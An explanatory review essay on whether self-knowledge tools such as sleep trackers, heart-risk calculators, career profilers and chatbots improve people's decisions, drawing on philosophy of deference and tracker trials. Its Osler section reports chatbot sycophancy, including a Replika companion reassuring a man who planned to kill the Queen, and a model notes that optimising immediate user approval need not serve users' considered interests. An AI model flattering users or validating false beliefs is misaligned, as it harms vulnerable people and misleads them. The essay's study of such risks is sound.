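# Do algorithmic self-knowledge tools improve people's decisions? The evidence

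## What self-knowledge tools do, and what would count as a better decision

A self-knowledge tool measures or predicts something about a person and reports it back to them. Examples include activity trackers, personality profiles, career recommenders, genetic risk scores and AI chatbots. In 2007, Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the Quantified Self, a network of people who track their own diet, sleep, mood and productivity. Its motto is "self-knowledge through numbers" (Osler, 2025, *Knowing oneself through and with AI*). Chatbots have since brought a looser version of this idea to far more people. Conversational AI has more than a billion users a month, according to Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs as Oracles*.

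Most of these products are based on the expectation that people who know more about themselves make better decisions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what each tool produces and on what counts as a better decision.

### Five kinds of tool

The simplest output is a count, such as a tracker's 7,412 steps today. A sleep score combines several measurements. Apple's watch shows a score from 0 to 100 each morning, with up to 50 points for length of sleep, 30 for a bedtime close to that of recent nights and 20 for few interruptions. It labels a score of 80 "OK" and 81 "High".

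A personality profile can come from a questionnaire, or a model can infer one from what a person has written or clicked. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins of people, a language model uses a passage of someone's writing to score them from 0 to 1 on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Translate digital footprints into detailed psychological profiles*, The Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge invites people to upload their Facebook or Twitter data and get back estimates of their personality, happiness and intelligence. Osler gives the example of Spotify, which sorts listeners into "listening personalities" such as The Connoisseur.

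Career tools turn answers into a list of occupations. The Interest Profiler, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, asks how much a person would like various work activities. One result on My Next Move's *Interest Profiler Shared Career List* has scores of 30 for Social, 26 for Enterprising, 21 for Investigative, 20 for Artistic, 11 for Realistic and 10 for Conventional. The site combines those scores with the amount of training the person is prepared for, and marks the matching careers "best fit" or "great fit".

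Disease calculators estimate a person's probability of developing a disease. US doctors can use PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure from factors including age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and smoking. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* includes sample results of a 4% risk over ten years and a 23% risk over thirty years. For a 45-year-old woman, a thirty-year risk of 23% is higher than that of about 93 in 100 women her age. A polygenic risk score estimates inherited risk from DNA by adding up the small effects of many gene variants.

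A chatbot has no fixed output. It gives a reading, in prose, of whatever problem the user describes. Cheng and colleagues sorted the personal questions people ask chatbots by what the user wants: an interpretation ("Why do I keep procrastinating?"), a judgement ("Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?"), a decision, such as what their fitness goals should be, or a personal message written for them. Each type has a milder counterpart that leaves the last step to the user. For example, a person who asks for common reasons for procrastination still has to work out which one applies.

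### From a group of people to one person's number

Suppose a calculator gives a 50-year-old woman a 14% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Researchers get this number from the records of people whose later health they already know. They find those who resemble her, called her reference class, and count how many had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If 140 out of 1,000 did, her personal prediction (a model's estimate about one individual) is 14%.

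Few people in any data set match her on ten or more inputs at once, so researchers fit an equation for how the frequency of illness varies with each input and use it to calculate her risk. The PREVENT team had data from more than 6.5 million US adults, according to the American Heart Association's *What PREVENT can tell you about heart disease risk* (2026). The equation still describes groups. The Association explains its 4% result as "4 out of 100 people like this patient", and the British calculator QRISK gives the average risk of people with the same risk factors.

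The 14% estimate means that about 14 in 100 women like her will fall ill, but the model cannot identify which ones. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* argues that doctors should not tell a patient with an 11% estimate that she has an 11% chance. They should ask her to picture 100 people with her risk factors, of whom 11 will develop the disease, and to bear in mind that another such 100 might produce 10 cases or 12.

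The harder problem is that "people like her" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 smoked and 66 of them fell ill, compared with 74 of the 700 who did not smoke. The risk is then 22% for smokers and about 11% for non-smokers. If the woman does not smoke, her figure drops from 14% to 11%, though nothing about her has changed. Both figures are correct for the group they describe. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that Alice belongs to many reference classes at the same time.

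The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a two-step procedure, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates with Eric, a patient with jaundice. The first step is to choose a class that Eric belongs to, such as all patients with jaundice. The second is to use the frequency of hepatitis in that class as the degree of belief that Eric has it. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrower classes contain fewer people, which tends to make their statistics less reliable. In a class of 20 near-identical people, one more case of hepatitis changes the estimate by five percentage points.

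*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no problem. Different methods can be calibrated on different groups, so a user should pick one that is calibrated on the groups she cares about. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 14% of the members it gives a 14% risk fall ill. Calibration can also be checked against data. Nobody can observe one person's probability, but a model must be wrong if its average prediction for a large group doesn't match the group's actual rate.

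That reply is incomplete, because two models can pass such checks and still give the same woman different risk estimates. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, described such differences between valid methods as well documented. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* measured them in English primary care. Individual predictions varied considerably depending on which inputs the model included, how it treated missing data and whether it allowed for changes in heart disease rates over time. The usual population-level checks did not detect this variation. Across England, the choice of model could wrongly classify 3.8 million patients as needing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

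*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) concludes that individual risk remains a puzzling concept, but that people can still use estimates of it if they remember that each one depends on the information used to make it. That seems about right for practical purposes. One of Dawid's examples is Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk differs for each woman. Both statements make sense if 87% means her risk given what the doctors knew.

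### Measuring, predicting and advising

A tool that measures something that has already happened, such as last night's sleep, can be checked against a better instrument. Apple (2025) compared the Apple Watch's 2022 sleep-stage algorithm with polysomnography, which records brain waves, breathing and movement and which specialists treat as the standard. The study covered 299 nights from 166 people. On the median night, the watch correctly labelled 97.9% of the time people spent asleep but only 75% of the time they spent awake. If someone lay awake for an hour, the watch would typically record about fifteen minutes of it as sleep. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, accordingly recommends reading its sleep score as a pattern over many nights.

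A score is also calculated from measurements by a formula, which the company can change. When Google replaced the formula behind its sleep score, it told users that their scores might fall by several points and that this didn't mean their sleep had suddenly gotten worse.

A prediction is about something that has not happened yet. Whether or not the woman with the 14% risk has a heart attack, that outcome alone does not show whether the prediction was right.

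Advice depends on two things that a prediction does not include, which are the effect of acting and what the person wants. PREVENT accepts a ZIP code as an optional input because where people live is associated with their health. Moving might therefore lower someone's estimated risk, but it would not necessarily protect their heart. Two people with the same 14% risk may also reasonably disagree about whether a daily pill is worth it. The American Heart Association calls its estimate a starting point and suggests that patients ask which factors drive their risk and what their options are for lowering it. The Department of Labor tells people to use their interest scores to explore careers, and tells employers not to use them for hiring.

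Chatbots blur these distinctions most, because a single reply may interpret a partner's text message, forecast where the relationship is heading and recommend leaving, all in the same confident tone.

### From output to benefit

A tool can help someone by informing them only if its output is accurate, the person believes it, the belief changes what they do, and that change helps. A study may test only one of these steps. For example, Apple's comparison of its watch with laboratory recordings tests accuracy, but not whether owning the watch helps anyone sleep better.

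People do not always believe that a risk calculator's result applies to them. In interviews for *People like you?*, a study of people with high blood pressure, about half the participants doubted that a risk tool could apply to them, often because they did not think the reference group was similar enough. None described their own risk as a probability, and several pointed at the people in the chart who fell ill and said they would be one of them. People can also believe a tool too readily. Deference means accepting a tool's result about oneself without weighing it against other evidence. Reliance means acting on the result, with or without such weighing, so someone who observes only the action cannot tell whether deference lay behind it.

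A large effect on belief can easily shrink to a small effect on health. In an invented example, a tool is right about 80% of people, half of those people believe it, 30% of the believers do something different, and half of those actions help. The tool then benefits 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of its users. Real steps are not independent in this way, and the calculation leaves out harm to people who believed a wrong output.

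Accuracy is the one link that a tool can sometimes do without. Cheng and colleagues compare good uses of an oracle to a coin flip, which carries no information about a person but can show her what she already wanted if the result disappoints her. Researchers can also remove accuracy by giving people false feedback, made-up information presented as a real measurement or prediction, so that any resulting change comes from the belief alone.

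### Four outcomes

Studies of these tools measure at least four outcomes and often treat one as a stand-in for another. The easiest to record is changed behaviour, such as walking more, taking a new medicine or applying for a different course. The second is decision quality, which is how well a choice serves the person's own aims given what they could have known at the time, so a sound decision can still end badly. The third is wellbeing, which is how the person's life goes and feels. The fourth is how well the person can judge for themselves after they stop using the tool.

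Changed behaviour does not prove better decisions. Of the two people with a 14% risk, the one who fears a heart attack far more than she minds pills starts a statin, and the one who minds the side effects more declines. Both may have decided well, but a trial that counts prescriptions would record one success and one failure. A wrong or merely persuasive output can also change behaviour, and people can start pursuing a number instead of the aim it was meant to serve. Osler quotes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's remark that "step counts are not the same as health".

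When no answer is correct for everyone, decision quality is hard to measure, but there are partial tests. Researchers can check whether people respond to their own results, with those who get bad news acting more and those who get good news acting less. If everyone moves the same way whatever their result, the tool is working as a nudge. Researchers can also ask people much later whether they stand by their choice. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in a formal model of a personal assistant, where R is the user's immediate approval of what the assistant did and U is the user's considered view at a later date. A developer who optimises R can raise it without raising U.

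Wellbeing also needs its own measurement. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether people had followed a chatbot's advice and how they felt weeks later. Advice-following rose without a matching gain in wellbeing.

Unaided judgement is the outcome researchers are least likely to measure, because testing it means taking the tool away and giving people a new problem. Cheng and colleagues name the loss of independent judgement among the risks that prompted their work, but they counted the kinds of questions people ask instead.

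### How to read a trial

A randomised trial assigns people by chance either to get the tool or to join a control group, which gets nothing or something neutral. Because only chance separates the groups, a later difference larger than chance would explain is due to the tool. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the control group talked about hobbies. Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later reported following the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. Without the control group, all 75.6% would have been attributed to the problem-focused sessions.

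In an invented trial, 100 people get a tracker and 100 do not. The tracker group averages 8,000 steps a day and the control group 7,000, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 2,500 steps in each group. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 1,000/2,500 = 0.4. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.4, about 66 in 100 tracker users walk more than the average person in the control group, so the groups overlap a good deal.

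A trial of another 200 people would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true difference. Here the range is about 300 to 1,700 extra steps. If it included zero, the data would be compatible with no effect.

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a second trial, with 800 people, finds a gain of 500 steps. It counts four times as much as the first, so the combined estimate is (1,000 + 4 × 500)/5 = 600 steps, with an interval from about 290 to 910. This calculation assumes both trials estimate the same effect. If the trackers or the people differ, analysts let the true effect vary between trials, which usually widens the interval.

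## When a prediction about oneself should help, and when deferring to it is a mistake

Information has practical value only if it can change a choice for the better. A test has no practical value for someone who would do the same thing whatever it showed, though knowing the result may bring satisfaction or worry. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate this value.

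### What a test is worth

Suppose a group of people has an average 8% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. A daily pill would cut each person's risk by 30%, but everyone considers its price, its side effects and the need to remember it as bad as 3 percentage points of risk. The pill is therefore worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10%, since 30% of 10% is 3 points. At 8% it removes 2.4 points, so without further information nobody should take it.

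Now 1,000 of these people take a test that puts 200 of them at 14% and the other 800 at 6.5%, which still averages 8%. For the 200, the pill removes 4.2 points of risk and the burden of taking it is equivalent to 3, so each gains 1.2 points. The 800 carry on as before and gain nothing. The average gain for everyone tested is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 points. Without the pill, 28 of the 200 would have had a heart attack or stroke. The pill prevents 8.4 of those, and the burden of taking it is equivalent to 6, so the net benefit is equivalent to preventing 2.4 cases per 1,000 people tested.

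That is the result when the test is accurate and everyone acts on it. If only half of the 200 take the pill, the gain halves to 0.12 points. If the test is pure noise, the 200 are a random selection with a real risk of 8%. Each of them who takes the pill gives up 3 points to avoid an expected loss of 2.4, and the average over all 1,000 is a loss of 0.12.

Most real tests fall between those extremes. Let *w* be the share of the reported difference that is real, so that people with a 14% result actually face a risk of 8 + 6*w* percent. If they all act on the 14%, the average effect is 0.36*w* − 0.12 points, which is positive only when *w* is above one third. A test with a *w* of one quarter is still informative, since its high-risk group has a 9.5% risk, which is above average. But people who take the 14% at face value and start the pill end up slightly worse off on average. Someone who knew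 the test's record would work out the 9.5%, decline the pill and lose nothing. In general, free information can't be expected to harm a person who gives it the weight it deserves, because she can still make the choice she would have made without it. The harm comes from giving it the wrong weight, or from side effects such as worry.

The gain also depends on people's preferences and prior beliefs. Someone who thinks the pill is as bad as 5 points of risk should refuse it even at 14%, and someone who puts it at 1 point should take it even at 6.5%, so the test helps neither of them. It helps only people who put the burden between 1.95 and 4.2 points. Prior beliefs can matter even more. If everyone in the group had wrongly believed that their risk was 20% and was already taking the pill, an accurate test would let 800 people stop, for a gain of 1.05 points each. The average gain would be 0.84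 points, three and a half times the original gain, because the test would correct a mistake.

### Replacing one's own evidence or adding to it

These sums don't settle how much a person should trust a tool over her own judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes one theory of epistemic authority, in which a source is an authority for someone if she rationally judges that it would reach a more accurate conclusion than she could alone. By that standard, most people rightly treat a calculator as an authority on long division.

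In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects "AI Preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange objects that AI systems are opaque, that their authority reinforces itself, and that they give few signs when they fail. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the user weighs the output along with other evidence.

Whether someone defers to a prediction or weighs it with what they already know can decide whether they take the pill. Suppose a woman gets a result of 6.5%, but her father had a heart attack at 45, which the test did not ask about. If that history doubles her risk, her real figure is 13% and the pill would leave her 0.9 points better off. If she lets the 6.5% replace what she knows, she misses that gain. But if the test had already counted her father's heart attack, adding it again would count it twice, and taking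 the pill would leave her 1.05 points worse off. To combine a prediction with her own knowledge, she has to know what went into the prediction. Lange concedes that the total evidence view is demanding in practice, and this is one reason why.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change the outcome it describes, because the person hears it and reacts. If all 200 people in the high-risk group take the pill, their risk falls from 14% to 9.8%, which is the purpose of giving them the prediction. A researcher who counted heart attacks ten years later might conclude that the test had overestimated their risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the pill.

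Forecasts about effort and achievement can be self-fulfilling. Suppose students have a 70% chance of passing a course if they keep working and a 20% chance if they give up, and they give up when they hear a forecast below 50%. Forecasts of 20% and 70% would then both be accurate, so accuracy can't show which one to give. A model that gave every student a forecast of 20% would be well calibrated, since about 20% would pass. But it would harm many of them, because about 70% would have passed if they had been given a forecast of 70%.

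A poor forecast discourages some students but makes others work harder, and some students relax after a good one. Reassurance could also undo the gain from the heart test. If one in ten of the 800 low-risk people stopped exercising and raised their risk by 3 points, the average loss would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 points, which equals the gain from the pill. The most direct evidence on how people react comes from experiments that gave them false information about themselves.

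A less dramatic version happens when a system reacts to its own effects. In Osler's example, TikTok registers some interest in pottery and shows a user more of it, until a passing curiosity becomes part of how she sees herself. Osler calls this "narrative railroading". Trackers can also change what people value. Drawing on C. Thi Nguyen's work, Osler describes someone who starts out wanting to learn French and ends up wanting praise from the Duolingo owl for meeting a daily target. The app's record of her streak would then be accurate, but a poor guide to how well the lessons help her learn French.

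One remedy is to give the student two forecasts, 70% if she keeps working and 20% if she stops. This describes her options and leaves the choice to her, whereas a single forecast depends on an assumption about what she will choose.

### Doyle and the Halo band

Casey Doyle, a philosopher at Binghamton University, makes a related objection in *Listening to algorithms*, which first appeared in 2024. The example is the Amazon Halo, a health band that inferred its wearer's emotional state from tone of voice. Doyle imagines a wearer who, going by his band's reading, announces that he is angry (recounted in Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves*, 2026). Most people would find that odd even if the band was right, and Doyle tries to explain why.

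An algorithm infers what is in someone's mind from what is generally true of people who sound or behave similarly. Doyle compares this with courts' use of statistical predictions about defendants, which raises the worry of "guilt by membership in a reference class". In both cases, Doyle writes, we feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to generalisations about groups we belong to. There is a further reason not to defer to an algorithm about one's own mind, because what a person believes, desires and intends is up to her. To hand the inquiry to an algorithm is "to surrender the job of making up our own minds".

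Agentialism is the philosophical view that knowing your own attitudes is closely connected to forming them in response to reasons. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky instead of searching your memory for past opinions about rain. Looking at the sky settles both what the weather is likely to be and what you believe about it. Philosophers call this transparency. If you learned from a model that 87% of people like you expect rain, you could guess your own opinion but would still have no view on the weather.

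In the abstract of a companion paper on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Doyle asks whether technology might undermine people's authority about their own minds and answers "No". Doyle also objects to deferring to other people, arguing in a 2019 paper that there is something suboptimal about doing so on what one thinks or wants. Another 2019 paper argues that even when an expert, such as a therapist, understands a person's mind better than she does, she has to reach some self-knowledge herself. Ning Fan published a critical discussion of the technology paper in 2025, and Doyle has a reply forthcoming.

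The argument applies to attitudes that people can form or revise for reasons, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. It does not apply to heart attack risk or last night's sleep, because nobody can decide what her risk is or how she slept. People who feel like exceptions to these predictions may be wrong. In the interview study described earlier, about half of the people with high blood pressure doubted that a risk tool could apply to them, but their doubt was not evidence that their arteries were unusual.

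Anger, Doyle's own example, is a difficult case. It responds to reasons to some extent, since people usually stop being angry when they learn that an insult was an accident. But it is also a bodily state that a microphone might detect before the speaker notices it. Someone who has snapped at three colleagues may do well to believe the band's reading, though the band cannot determine whether they had a reason to be angry.

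Doyle restricts the argument to "pure deference", so it does not apply to a person who treats the band's report as a reason to stop and think. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that deference is the wrong way to know one's own mind. Showing that people who defer also make worse choices would take separate evidence.

### Brown's reply: a tool can raise the question

Brown accepts that there is something wrong with pure deference but denies that listening to algorithms has to involve it. Brown invents Hao, a man in his forties who knows that he is bisexual but has been with his wife since his early twenties and rarely thinks about it. He notices that his social media feed is full of LGBTQ+ content and begins to wonder how much this part of himself matters to him. In a similar real case, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending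 series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations led Hao and House to consider a question that only they could answer, and neither formed a belief by deferring to an algorithm.

Brown compares this to a mother whose brash son wants to become an oncologist. She asks him how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. The question helps him know himself, although she hasn't told him what he wants. People have always learned about themselves partly from others, and Brown sees no reason to exclude algorithms, which may pick up things that a sister or friend has missed.

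A hint that is usually wrong can still be useful if it is easy to check, even when acting on it unchecked would do harm. Suppose a feed's hints about someone are right one time in ten, and that she gains 20 units by acting on a correct hint and loses 5 by acting on a wrong one. If she acts on every hint, she loses 2.5 units per hint on average (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5). If she checks each hint first, at a loss of 1 unit, and acts only on the correct ones, she gains 1 unit per hint on average (0.1 × 20 − 1).

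Brown's own counterexample shows what happens without the checking. Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and cuts down contact with her relatives. In fact the platform shows her that content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, so she was reflecting on a false premise. Brown concludes that recommendations have to come with their reasons, and that "users like you" is not enough. The user needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address, and how much each one counts.

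There is a good case for caution about feeds in particular, because their designers build them to predict attention. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown quotes, a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. In Brown's example of a person who stops on a video for twelve seconds, the platform records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoys such videos, found this one eye-catching but thinks it a waste of time, hates it, or wasn't watching because her spouse was talking to her.

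Brown also cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Without any incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Their earlier use was evidently a poor guide to what they wanted, so a profile built on it would have been a poor guide too.

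Asking for explanations is sensible, but Brown doesn't show that they would lead people to weigh a recommendation more carefully. A second system produces some current explanations after the fact, and these may not reflect how the recommender works. Explanations could even increase deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* links chatbots' displays of step-by-step reasoning with people believing that the chatbots know more and deferring to them more. A reason helps only a person who can check it, as Farah could have checked "because you live in Whitechapel" at once.

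Brown's other argument against Doyle is that decision theorists such as Richard Pettigrew think it is rational to use statistics about similar people when making a major choice. This doesn't quite answer Doyle's point, which is about what a person believes, wants or intends now. She can settle those questions by thinking about them, but thinking may not settle Pettigrew's question of how much she would value an experience she has not yet had.

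### Paul and Pettigrew on choices that change people

Pettigrew's defence is a response to the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that some experiences are "epistemically transformative", meaning that they teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way. A standard example is Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. However much she reads about the physics of colour, she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she goes outside. Becoming a parent is like this for some people.

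Choices such as whether to become a parent cause trouble for the usual method of rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. Someone who doesn't know what being a parent is like can't say how much she would value it, so she can't do this calculation. Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, concludes that she can't make the decision rationally, at least if she bases it on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. This conclusion doesn't cover someone who adopts a relative's orphaned child out of duty, because she isn't relying on a forecast of her own experience.

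Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, answers that a person can treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. She can list the values she might place on being a parent and give each a probability based on what parents report. In Pettigrew's simplified example, 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, so the expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8. If she values remaining childless at zero and is sure that an agency would accept her, she shouldn't apply to adopt.

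Paul replies that such a choice would not really be the person's own, because she would be replacing her own perspective with statistics and facing "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that Paul has confused two kinds of deference. Adopting the majority's opinion on a moral question teaches someone nothing about her own values, whereas other parents' experience is evidence about how she herself would feel. Pettigrew seems to be right on this point. The figures are one input to the choice, and she still has to decide how to compare a child with a career and how much risk of a −12 she is willing to run.

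The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different objection that is harder to dismiss, because it is the reference class problem again. The 30% figure for regret covers all parents, but the person choosing may be a gay man, or hope to adopt, or have a large family nearby to help. Suppose that among adoptive parents with plenty of support the shares were 25% at 10, 60% at 3 and 15% at −12. The expected value would be +2.5, and the advice would reverse.

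Moss concludes that probabilities taken from the wider group do not amount to knowledge when so much is at stake, and so cannot justify the choice. Pettigrew objects that the same reasoning would apply to a doctor choosing a treatment that works for 98% of patients, so the problem is not specific to transformative choices. Pettigrew also argues that if the probabilities are not knowledge for this reason, they are not justified either, so the idea of knowledge adds nothing. These objections may settle the philosophical question, but anyone using a tool that compares her with "people like you" still faces the practical difficulty of basing a high-stakes choice on group probabilities.

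Choices can also complicate prediction by changing what people value. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 draft, published 2019) gives the example of Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so conservation, which leaves some room for self-direction, would suit her, and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and be marginally happier than she would have been in conservation. A career tool that matches jobs to her present interests would recommend conservation, while one trained on people's later satisfaction might recommend the police, and both predictions could be accurate.

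Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collection of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of their values. With invented numbers, Aneri might now rate conservation at 8 and police work at 4, but rate police work at 8.5 if she became an officer. Conservation scores 8 on any weighting, provided that working in it would leave her values unchanged. Police work would score higher only if she gave her present values less than one ninth of the weight, and no prediction can determine how much weight they should get.

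Testimony from people who have made the choice has the same limitation. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul discusses an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Your gut feeling is that it would be disgusting, while the vampires all report that it is wonderful. The vampires are honest, but their tastes have changed. *Value of risk in transformative experience* separately challenges Pettigrew's method, arguing that risk is part of what makes some of these experiences valuable and that the standard way of assigning numbers to outcomes has trouble representing this.

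Paul's argument applies most strongly to choices such as parenthood, emigration or a new career, but it also applies to some extent in medicine. The woman with the 14% risk had to say how many percentage points of risk reduction would make the pill worth taking. That depends on how bad a stroke would be, and someone who has never had one can only guess.

### Osler on stories about oneself

Paul and Pettigrew discuss people who are choosing between options they can name. People often ask chatbots for help earlier, when they are still trying to understand what has happened to them. Osler describes telling Claude about a difficult conversation at work and being told how brave she had been. The reply gives her a way of seeing the event that she might not have found by herself, though it contains no number or forecast.

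Osler worries about narrative deference, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for giving another person the authority to say what happened in an experience central to one's life story. For example, someone who has lost her memory of an illness may rely on a relative's account. A chatbot cannot fill that role exactly, because it did not witness the events. Osler thinks users may defer to it anyway, because it seems both like a person in conversation and like an impartial machine that has read everything. Its training data contain stereotypes about race, gender and sexuality, which can pass into an interpretation that sounds objective.

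Osler also describes the opposite danger, that the user has too much control. Chatbots tend to agree with people, so a user can get one to confirm almost any story. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. Friends and relatives are also unreliable, and Osler notes that families can hold people to their childhood mistakes for decades, but a sister will at least show some doubt about a claim she knows is false.

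Trackers can help or hinder. A person with recurrent depression might see from her mood records that previous episodes passed within a few weeks, which is hard to believe in the middle of one. But reading years of gloomy entries might make it harder for someone to think of herself as a person who could be happy.

Osler identifies a risk that the other theories don't cover, since no laboratory instrument can check a person's interpretation of their own life. The argument doesn't show how common the harm is. Chail's case is extreme, and we can't tell from it what would have happened without Replika. A fair test would compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use, which might be a friend, a diary or nothing.

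### What researchers should see if the theories are right

Accurate predictions should help most when a mistaken belief keeps someone from doing something easy. Suppose that applying to a college takes a student an evening, which she values at 1 unit, and that she values a place at 10. If she believes her chance is 5%, applying doesn't look worthwhile. If her chance is really 40%, an accurate prediction will lead her to apply and gain her 3 units on average. Telling a smoker that his heart risk is a few points higher than he thought should change little, because he already knew that smoking was bad for him and quitting is hard. If a tool had equally large effects on people whose beliefs were already correct, that would suggest it was working as a nudge rather than by correcting beliefs.

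A tool can also help people without changing average behavior. If 100 people start the pill after a high result and 100 stop after a low one, the number of prescriptions stays the same even though all 200 are better off.

If predictions alter their own outcomes, students who receive gloomy forecasts should do worse than equally able students who receive none. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who sees an accurate forecast, or by giving false feedback. Comparing people with good and bad forecasts will not show the effect, because those with bad forecasts usually had poorer prospects to begin with.

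Lange's distinction implies that people who let a tool replace their own judgement will do as well as people who combine the two, as long as the tool is right. The first group should do worse when the tool makes a mistake that the user could have noticed, such as leaving out a father's heart attack. A study has to include some wrong outputs to measure this difference.

Doyle's claim is about what deference is, so no trial could refute it directly, but it does suggest a testable prediction. People who have accepted a tool's prediction of what they want should be able to offer fewer reasons for wanting it, and should give it up more readily when the prediction changes. People who defer to a tool about their blood pressure should show neither effect. Brown's proposal is easier to test, by randomly assigning some users to learn why they received a recommendation. Those who learn that the reason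 was their postcode should stop drawing conclusions about their character from it. If they don't, explanations don't provide the protection Brown expects.

For major life choices, Pettigrew's view implies that reports from similar people will predict someone's later satisfaction better than her own attempt to imagine the experience. Paul could accept that result and still object, because her complaint was about whose decision it is. Researchers could also ask people who followed the statistics whether they feel the choice was their own.

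Osler worries about both narrative deference and flattery in chatbots, and the two should affect people's accounts of a quarrel differently. If people defer to the chatbot's narrative, those who begin with opposite accounts should both move towards its interpretation. If the chatbot flatters them, each should keep their original account and become more certain of it. Researchers could tell the two effects apart by recording each person's account before and after the conversation, and then asking the other party to the quarrel what happened.

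## Randomised trials of activity and sleep trackers

Most people who buy a step counter already know they should walk more. If a tracker helped only by correcting mistaken beliefs, it would mainly help people who misjudge themselves, such as someone who thinks she walks 8,000 steps a day but really walks 4,000. In trials, people who get trackers walk more on average. It is much less clear how much of that gain comes from the information, or whether the extra walking makes them healthier.

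### More steps, but little sign of better health

*Wearable Devices to Improve Physical Activity and Reduce Sedentary Behaviour* (Longhini, Marzaro and colleagues, 2024) is an umbrella review, or review of reviews, that covers 51 systematic reviews and 302 separate studies of adults. The median estimate was 1,312 extra steps a day, or about 13 minutes of walking at 100 steps a minute, and half the estimates fell between 627 and 1,854. For moderate-to-vigorous activity, meaning brisk walking or anything harder, the median gain was 58 minutes a week. The evidence on sitting is weaker, since only two of six meta-analyses found that trackers reduced it.

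Longhini and colleagues rated 29 of the 53 meta-analyses as moderate certainty, meaning the true effect is probably close to the estimate. They rated 21 as low certainty, so the true effect may differ substantially, and could not rate the other three. They also had "critically low" confidence in 72.5% of the reviews. The most common weakness that the rating system treats as critical was not listing the excluded studies. This does not necessarily bias a result, but 29 reviews did not search thoroughly enough, which could bias their results.

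The threshold for a gain large enough to matter was 1,235 steps a day, a figure taken from the average effect in one of the larger tracker reviews. A gain above it is at least as large as trackers usually produce, but that is no evidence that it improves anyone's health.

Other reviews express the gain as an effect size. *Consumer-Based Wearable Activity Trackers Increase Physical Activity Participation* (Brickwood, Watson and colleagues, 2019) combined trials of devices sold to the public and found an effect of 0.24 on daily steps, which means that about 59 in 100 tracker users walk more than the average person in the control group. *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* (Tang, Moore and colleagues, 2020) found a larger effect of 0.45 across 12 trials, but the results varied far more than chance would explain, and there were signs that small trials with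 disappointing results had gone unpublished. The seven trials that counted steps had consistent results, with an effect of 0.33. The four trials that measured weight showed no clear effect.

Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues (2026) looked for benefits beyond walking in *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a review of 44 trials with 4,148 people aged 60 or over who had conditions such as diabetes, lung disease or stroke. Around the end of the programmes, which typically lasted 12 weeks, people with trackers were taking 1,671 more steps a day than people who had received little or no help. The trials varied so much that the reviewers rated this estimate as very low certainty. Six trials with 643 people followed up at about 12 months and found a gain of 1,838 steps a day, which the reviewers rated as moderate certainty. A single trial of 53 people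 followed up at two years and estimated a gain of 315 steps, but the true gain could easily be zero.

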